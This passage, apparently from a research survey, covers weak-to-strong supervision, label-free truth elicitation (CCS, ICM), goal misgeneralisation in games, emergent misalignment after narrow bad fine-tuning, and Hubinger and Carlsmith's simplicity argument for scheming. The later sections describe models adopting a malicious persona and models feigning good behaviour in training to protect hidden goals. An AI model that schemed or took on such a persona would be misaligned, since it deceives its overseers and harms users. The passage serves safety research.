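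The same group examined a different loss, reverse KL, in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025). Ordinary training is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, from the supervisor to the student. Reverse KL measures it from the student to the supervisor instead. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.99, the ordinary KL divergence is 2.62 and the reverse is 1.14, so reverse KL penalises the student much less for contradicting an unsure supervisor. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of only 0.01 and the student still gives it 0.99, both are 4.50. Reverse KL therefore doesn't make it easier for a student to contradict a supervisor that is confidently wrong.

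Under two assumptions, Yao and colleagues proved that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree:

$$\text{KL}(\text{truth},\text{student})\le \text{KL}(\text{truth},\text{supervisor})-\text{KL}(\text{student},\text{supervisor})$$

They assume that fine-tuning searches a convex set of functions, and compare this to adjusting only the network's last layer. They also assume that some function in this set gives exactly the right answers when applied to the student's existing representation. This is close to assuming that the student already has the relevant concept in a usable form. The theorem therefore shows what natural abstractions would make possible, but it isn't evidence that models have them.

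In experiments with small GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons, and a reversed version of cross-entropy also improved the confidence loss. The benefit was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor, where accuracy was 95.3% with reverse KL and 95.1% without it. Reverse KL was also riskier when the labels were very bad. When Yao and colleagues swapped half the labels in one experiment, accuracy with reverse KL fell to 45%, compared with 54% for ordinary KL.

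Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the salience explanation for two-layer networks. In their model, each task depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions, and pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to s dimensions. The student can then find the direction from about s^1.5 weakly labeled examples. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without the pretrained knowledge would need at least about 10,000.

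Awano and Suzuki don't guarantee that the model will find the direction more accurately than the supervisor did. Their result explains how flawed labels can efficiently draw out a concept, which is only part of what Burns and colleagues observed. They also assume that pretraining has found the right s dimensions, and their experiments used only synthetic data.

Salience can also mislead the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks with a misleading clue, such as the background when telling cows from camels, if most cows are in pastures and most camels are in deserts. In the paper's mathematical model, the clue is usually simpler to represent than the animal. The student beats its supervisor, given enough labels, if unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, make up the same proportion of the supervisor's training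 data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

This would be a practical problem for human supervision, because the cases developers most want a capable model to handle are often rare among the cases people have learned from.

Liu and colleagues also found that students gain more when their representations differ from the supervisor's. If the representations converge so completely that the student shares the supervisor's confusions, it will correct fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The argument for weak supervision therefore depends on the student sharing the intended concept but not the supervisor's mistakes about it.

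Their remedy also uses confidence. After training the student on the weak labels, they retrained it on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This consistently improved results for ten pairs of models on several image benchmarks, and nobody had to identify the unusual pictures. Burns and colleagues had tried selecting examples by the supervisor's confidence, which helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

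### When people's mistakes are easy to learn

Human mistakes may be salient to a language model trained on human writing, which would make the human simulator easy to learn. Burns and colleagues consider this a major difference between their experiments and real human supervision. Their students had not been trained to predict small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than the smaller ones did. With human supervisors, larger students could copy more mistakes than smaller ones.

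To test how much this matters, they made the supervisor trivial to imitate by including its answer in every question. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The loss still helped on several tasks, but it lost most of its benefit. This is an extreme case, since no human supervisor's mistakes are so easy to predict, but it shows that rewarding confidence does little to prevent unintended behaviour that is easy to learn.

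One reply is that many human mistakes are hard to predict. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. The student mostly ignored random errors and often kept improving throughout training, but it quickly learned errors on the longest questions. But people are likely to make the same mistakes on questions that are too hard for them, and a student could learn those mistakes more easily than random ones.

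The November 2025 post proposes limiting how much the student can learn from its supervisor. Each label would count as weak evidence, and later labels would count for less and less, so that their total influence stays below a fixed limit. Suppose the intended behaviour starts with a 20-bit advantage over imitation and the labels can shift the comparison by at most 15 bits. Then imitation cannot win, however many mistakes the supervisor makes. But the same limit prevents the labels from teaching the student a task that starts more than 15 bits behind some other behaviour. Developers would have to choose the limit without knowing either number, and the author admits that the formal details are unfinished.

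It is also unclear whether the method can draw out knowledge that no person has. Burns and colleagues' language models had probably seen people answer similar questions correctly during pretraining, so the students may have learned only to answer as a competent person would. The post suggests that the limit may be roughly the best human performance in the training data. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern because its students had never seen labeled pictures before they learned from AlexNet, though the categories were still ones that people use.

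Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that a superhuman model will have a concept such as honesty that is natural enough to elicit and that extends to new cases as people would want if they understood everything the model does. Their experiments can't test this assumption, because calculating PGR requires correct labels. EleutherAI points out that developers would face the same difficulty with a real superhuman model, since checking whether it had generalised as they wanted would require answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision provides.

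## Rewarding consistency without labels

A student model can't copy its supervisor's mistakes if it never sees the supervisor's labels, so some methods use none. They search a pretrained model for a concept that behaves as truth should, for instance one that never applies to both a statement and its negation. Developers can check for that pattern without knowing which of the two statements is true, so in principle the search also works on questions nobody can answer.

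### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes-or-no question, they write two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's representation of each. The easiest difference to find would be the final word, so they remove it by subtracting the average "Yes" representation from the representation of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No".

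A linear classifier, or probe, then turns each representation into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over the questions, where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term requires the two to add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because it is small only if the probe confidently rejects at least one statement. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, the first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09:

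| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With only the first term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. With only the second, it could reject every statement.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 82% on that model, so it could find correct answers the model wasn't giving.

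They explained these results by claiming that few other features in a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth. If so, consistency could be used instead of labels to identify truth.

### Consistent features other than truth

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers, so Burns and colleagues had to score each probe's answers both as given and flipped, and report the higher accuracy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the problem extends well beyond this symmetry.

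The probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of words. It would give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. With the word-count property, it would correctly answer yes to "Are cats mammals?", which has three words, but wrongly answer no to "Is Paris in France?", which has four.

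Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe, however imperfect, can be altered to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. For example, swapping 0.8 and 0.3 in the table's first row reverses the answer without changing either term of the loss, and one can do the same for any choice of questions.

These proofs show that the other probes exist, but not that a linear probe can implement them or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the right answer was whether the review was positive. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

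A direction that encoded only which random word was present would give both statements in a pair the same probability, which the loss penalises. So the model must have represented some combination of the random word and the proposed answer, prominently enough for the probe to find it.

In a more realistic version, each prompt contained an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked anyone's beliefs, since checking whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer would give the same result.

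They then replaced the explicit opinion with a few examples of Alice sorting short texts by topic. She disliked capitalism, so she gave the wrong topic for texts about companies and the right topic for all others. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting parameters.

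CCS also mostly agreed with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pairs differ most and does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency term contributes little and that both methods find whatever is most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the final word, and CCS then relies on truth being the next most prominent.

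*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) asks for more consistency by adding two requirements for problems with several worked solutions: solutions that reach the same answer should get the same verdict, and different answers should compete with one another. These requirements would rule out "Banana", which has nothing to do with the answers. But as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out, we would expect every yes-or-no variable to have the basic property, and the stricter ones hold for anything structured like a set of beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to keep confusing the truth with people's beliefs because those beliefs can be about as consistent.

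### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve the problem by adding a different kind of requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), assigns true-or-false labels to a whole set of examples and scores the set by

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})\;-\;\text{number of contradictions}$$

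The first part is mutual predictability, which is high if the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. Labelling solutions by whether they are correct should score well, because a model that has the concept of correctness can recognise it from examples and continue the pattern. Labelling every example "true" would also score well, so the second part uses simple rules to prevent this, such as "two different answers to one problem can't both be right".

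No computer could try every possible labelling of a few thousand examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. It resolves any contradictions this creates, which may mean changing earlier labels.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks over time, so that an early mistake doesn't trap the search.

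With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has about a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps. The separate repair step matters because contradictions lower the score very little. With α at 50 and each contradictory pair counted twice, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to offset a contradiction.

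Wen and colleagues then used the labels to prompt or fine-tune the same pretrained model and compared its accuracy with that of a model given labels from outside:

| Task | With ICM's labels | With outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
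| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) | not tested |

On the third task, training with ICM worked better than training on human labels. However, the test answers were the majority vote of four people, so the ICM-trained model was better at matching a human consensus than a model trained on individual people's labels. The blog task is better evidence of going beyond human supervision, since people were only about 60% accurate on it.

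The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model produced these scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tests the limits of ICM with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No search of this kind could have succeeded, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. The failure confirms that ICM can only bring out a concept the model already connects with the task. It tells us less about the case that worries Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model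 has the right concept but a wrong one is more prominent.

### Coherence as description length

Of the methods so far, ICM comes closest to penalising conditional description length, because a label that the pretrained model predicts with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence as the log-probability of a whole set of answers, with each one predicted from those before it, and prove that maximising it is equivalent to minimising description length under the pretrained model's prior.

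Suppose the model, once it has seen the pattern, predicts each truth label with probability 0.90 and each label for what most people believe with probability 0.95. Over 1,000 questions, the truth labels take about 152 bits to encode and the popular-belief labels about 74. The search would choose popular belief, even though both concepts are natural and the model represents both well.

ICM differs slightly from this ideal because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Its score therefore leaves out the information needed to establish the pattern in the first place.

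Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among penalties on description length, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior anyone can obtain. This is reasonable for school mathematics, but a prior learned from what people write may be a poor approximation for questions on which people are systematically wrong. The same prior also gives popular beliefs short descriptions. The theorem assumes that the learner has some correct labels, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that coherence is enough without any.

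### Simpler baselines and harder datasets

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by clarifying the task. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, while enforcing logical consistency, closed 83–100% of the gap.

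One benchmark's consistency rule also leaked information about the correct labels. On the misconceptions task, Wen and colleagues counted labels as consistent if answers to the same question got the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city, the model in effect learned that "London", "Rome", "Moscow" and "Saint Petersburg" were either all right or all wrong, so recognising one obvious mistake was enough to label all four.

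Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and stopping at the peak would again require correct labels. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to around 30,000 raised accuracy by about ten percentage points with correct labels, but by less or not at all with the unsupervised methods they tested. Their explanation is that large training runs teach the model new things, which searching its existing concepts can't do.

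Coherence does seem to matter, though. Wen and colleagues randomly altered correct labels until they were as inaccurate as ICM's, and the model learned less from them than from ICM's.

Most of the same group then built datasets containing other features that a method could pick up instead of truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, using the feedback procedure in place of ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. We would expect this if the loss in accuracy depends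 on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

Another test used politicians' statements that fact-checkers had rated, where political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. Every method found political leaning when prompted for it, and nearly every method still found it when prompted for factual accuracy instead. The exception, which combined many PCA directions, didn't solve a similar problem with online comments, where methods prompted to detect sexual content tended to detect toxicity.

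Methods without labels also did poorly when the training set had almost no examples of the thing to detect. When at least 99% of the sequences of computer commands were safe, no such method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger had an 87% chance with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only a 67% chance with a smaller one.

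The other was questions without a factual answer. Given a mix of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. According to the group's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the feedback procedure ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct, which is a coherent way to label the data but has little to do with truth.

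Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they admit that mixing mathematics with politics is artificial. They also point out that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use.

### When developers choose the consistent behaviour

Consistency is much easier to use if developers know in advance what should stay the same. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to respond as it would without irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion or the wrapping that disguises a harmful request. Training the model to match the outputs it gives without the cue protected better against jailbreaks than training it to match its internal activations, but the second method had almost no effect on how often it refused harmless requests.

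The training target comes from the prompt without the cue, and the developers decide which cues are irrelevant. Training therefore doesn't require discovering a concept, and it can't correct an answer that was already wrong without the cue.

### How many consistent concepts a model has

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) deliberately used ICM's ability to find different concepts. They put a description of a group in the prompt, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one political party, and had ICM infer the group's opinions. A model shown these opinions predicted the group's other answers about as well as one shown real survey results (71.7% against 71.2% for countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for political affiliations). Predictions were about eight points worse when the model was shown labels that were equally accurate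 but less coherent.

The search did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or political independents over using the description alone, and it made those for Brazil worse. But where it worked, one model contained several coherent sets of opinions, and changing the description was enough to change which one the search returned. High coherence therefore can't by itself show that the search has found the truth, or the values the model's developers intended.

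Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so developers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, one for each political group, superstition or famous person reflected in the text the model had to predict. The number may matter less than it seems if, as Burns also argued, a short list of correct answers is enough to identify the feature that tracks the truth.

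The list must also include questions that have different answers under each concept, which is harder to arrange. Mahbub and colleagues found that human answers helped most on the questions where the model was least sure of a group's views, and they could get those answers by asking people. To separate truth from what people believe, developers would need correct answers to questions that people get wrong. Without them, the result depends on which concept is more prominent, and adding a sentence about Alice can change that without making the truth any more complicated.

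## When the unintended behaviour is the simpler one

A penalty on complexity helps only if the intended behaviour is simpler than every other behaviour that fits the training data, including those nobody has thought of. In several experiments an unintended behaviour was easier to learn, and in the best-studied case this was probably because the model already had a compact concept of bad character.

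### Goal misgeneralisation in games

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its developers rewarded.

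The goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the real goal or provide more frequent feedback. But they did not measure how complex either goal was, so the result shows only which was easier for these agents to learn. Even within one agent, the part that chose the moves learned a different proxy from the part that predicted future reward.

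Success rates alone can obscure the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from better dodging.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Both changes worked through the task loss, by making "go right" fit the training data less well. If "go right" is the simpler goal, a penalty on complexity would have favoured it and worked against these changes.

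The unintended behaviour was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was instead placed anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Following colour had worked as well as following shape during training, so the choice depended on the agents' built-in biases.

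### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

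*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version is the more informative control because its code was nearly the same, so the models seem to have responded to what the code implied about whoever wrote it. But Nadaf could not reproduce the difference in the answers of a model with 14 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

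In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also got it with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

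### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues investigated why training doesn't produce this narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters gives a low loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the parameters are perturbed. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently had a lower loss on the narrow data itself.

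Weight decay favours something like efficiency, and stability resembles a low local learning coefficient. The unintended behaviour was simpler by both standards, so a penalty based on either would presumably have favoured it more strongly.

Researchers could still get the narrow solution by adding a different penalty. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions have moved from the original model's. Suppose that the two solutions fit the medical data equally well but differ as follows (the numbers are invented):

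| Solution | Task loss | Size of parameter change | KL divergence on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice about everything | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bad advice about medicine only | 0.50 | 3 | 0.02 |

With a weight of 0.01 on the size of the parameter change, the totals are 0.51 for the solution that gives bad advice about everything and 0.53 for the narrow one, so training favours the general solution. Raising that weight widens the gap. Adding the KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 changes the totals to 0.550 and 0.532, so training favours the narrow solution. Both penalties are meant to keep the model close to where it started, but a small change to the parameters can cause a large change in behaviour.

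Zhang and colleagues looked for a better solution without a penalty by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No run did meaningfully better on general questions while fitting the training data equally well. They couldn't tell whether all the runs had reached the same solution or several solutions with the same problem. In most of their other experiments, models that fitted the bad data more closely were also more misaligned in general.

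### A shared representation of bad character

If the broad solution is easy because the model already has a concept for it, models trained on different bad data should end up using the same concept. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in such models, and reduced misalignment in one model using a direction taken from another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether such models also share internal components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head doing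 so would be less than one in a thousand.

Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output had these effects:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

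These percentages come from only nine questions. All three copies started from the same model, so the results don't show that separately pretrained models would converge. A good deal of misalignment also remained in the medical copy.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal values into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after bad training. Of the 2.1 million features, one they called the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

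Nadaf looked for the concept in a model before it had any bad training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference between the two runs lay in largely the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

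However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one subject may be part of the general disposition. If so, the narrow behaviour is the general one with a restriction added, which would explain why the narrow one is harder to learn. Nadaf's model had already been through ordinary assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether the concept came from pretraining.

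One of Nadaf's measurements complicates the link with simplicity. If the disposition were simple in the sense of the learning coefficient, we might expect some directions along which the loss hardly changes. Nadaf found none, and the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions Nadaf examined as along random ones. Nadaf measured the original model, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that the general solution is stable after training. But the evidence better supports calling the disposition "simple" because a small change to the model can produce it than because the loss is flat around it.

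These results are good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis in an area that had little. Flawed code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators have almost no words in common. A model that generalises from one to the others must represent something that connects them, and people would connect them in much the same way, as signs of malice or recklessness. But the same concept caused the failure, because without a compact idea of bad character, the model might have learned only to write flawed code.

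A compact concept of good character could help developers. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such repairs can be incomplete. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with a system prompt about coding it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight. Behaving well unless the prompt resembles the bad training data is presumably more complicated than behaving well everywhere, so here training left the model with a behaviour that was neither intended nor the simplest.

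### Seven ways to keep a lesson narrow

Developers often want a model to learn something from data without generalising everything the data implies. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods for doing this. In their first test, the model had to learn to give harmful advice about medicine while behaving well on everything else. They gave each method about 300 examples of good behaviour, which they call alignment data:

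| Method | How it uses the alignment data | Result in the medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Adds it to the training set, sometimes with extra weight | No benefit without extra weight; with it, the model learned the task less well |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's answers to it | One of the two best |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones | One of the two best |
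| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in how the model represents it | Still a trade-off |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect it | Still a trade-off |
| Safe LoRA | Doesn't use it; restricts the update to directions linked with earlier safety training | Poor |
| O-LoRA | Learns it in a separate set of parameter changes | Poor |

No method produced both good behaviour and full performance on the task. In a second test, a small model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which every answer a user proposed was correct. It became better at mathematics, but it also began to agree with users who were wrong. Gradient projection did best in this test, though the results varied a lot between the six training runs.

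None of the seven methods penalises complexity. The better ones specify what should stay the same, which developers have to decide for themselves.

Azarbal and colleagues also ran a toy version of the experiment, which shows the role of simplicity more clearly. They taught a model to assign colours to points based on their position and an accompanying word. They then retrained it with different colours, using only words for positive emotions. The model learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other kind of word fell to zero. This is what we would expect if it had learned "use the new colours" instead of the longer rule "use the new colours after words for positive emotions". Adding one word from another category fixed little beyond that word. With five, the improvement began to spread to other categories.

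*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also found that a KL penalty works well, reducing general misalignment by about 95%. But the penalty stopped the model from learning harmless tasks whose logic was very different from what it was used to. The paper therefore recommends mixing in carefully selected safety examples. This seems to conflict with the poor result for mixed training in *Selective Generalization*, but the choice of examples may explain the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse set.

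Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and remove it afterwards. The instruction accounts for the bad examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In effect, this makes a narrow solution ("behave badly when told to") easy to express, whereas a stronger simplicity bias would leave the ranking of solutions unchanged.

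Nadaf found that this kind of framing reduced the push towards misalignment in the first step of training, but did not test the fully trained model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing the model's descriptions of itself into the training data worked better than inoculation for GPT-4.1. The training data in that comparison was a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, so developers can't prevent the problem just by removing harmful examples.

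### How pretraining affects which character is easiest

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already represents, the pretraining data should affect which characters are easy to select. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the misaligned characters come from. In four open models, fine-tuning that caused misalignment strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbroken" assistants, and weakened features for refusing requests and for being an assistant. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

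Vetter and colleagues then looked for text that activated these features. The real pretraining data is secret, so they searched a million web documents instead, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

Either the question-and-answer form or the model's phrasing could account for this. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the form is responsible. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, and both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. The effect of the highest-rated answers suggests that some emergent misalignment is simply the loss of earlier safety training.

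Developers could try to make a good character easier to learn by filtering the pretraining data or adding to it. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Tice and others, who found that what a model learned about AI in pretraining still influenced its behaviour later. But a story about a well-behaved AI is also consistent with an AI that is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

A story is evidence against the second possibility only if that AI might have acted differently. Suppose that a scheming character would take 5% of the opportunities that such stories describe. After 100 stories in which the AI passes up an opportunity, the odds of that character relative to an honest one fall to about 1/170 of what they were. If the scheming character is patient enough to pass up every opportunity in the stories, the odds don't change.

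### Simple goals and scheming

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has argued that a simplicity bias may favour scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect another goal. As Carlsmith describes it, Hubinger's toy analysis divides a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that aligned and scheming models differ only in the goal. An aligned model needs the particular goal its developers specified, whereas a scheming model can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps to protect any of them. Training with a simplicity bias can therefore produce a scheming model with whichever of these goals has the shortest description.

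Carlsmith pictures concepts as a numbered list. If the intended goal is at position 12,634 and a goal that would motivate scheming is in the first 100, pointing to the scheming goal takes at least 7 fewer bits (at most about 6.6, instead of 13.6).

How much 7 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If the only reason is that simpler algorithms free up parameters, saving 7 out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training selects a model, as Hubinger seems to assume, the scheming goal is about 126 times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't simply accept that assumption, and no experiment described here settles the question.

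Carlsmith also objects that a scheming model must work out when to behave well and when to stop, which may take extra machinery. The argument also implies, oddly, that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and expects any goals that emerge to have some connection with training. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, that should favour the intended goal as well.

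A strong simplicity bias could even remove the motive for scheming. A model schemes so that its current goal survives training. If training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones however well the model behaves, scheming doesn't protect the goal.

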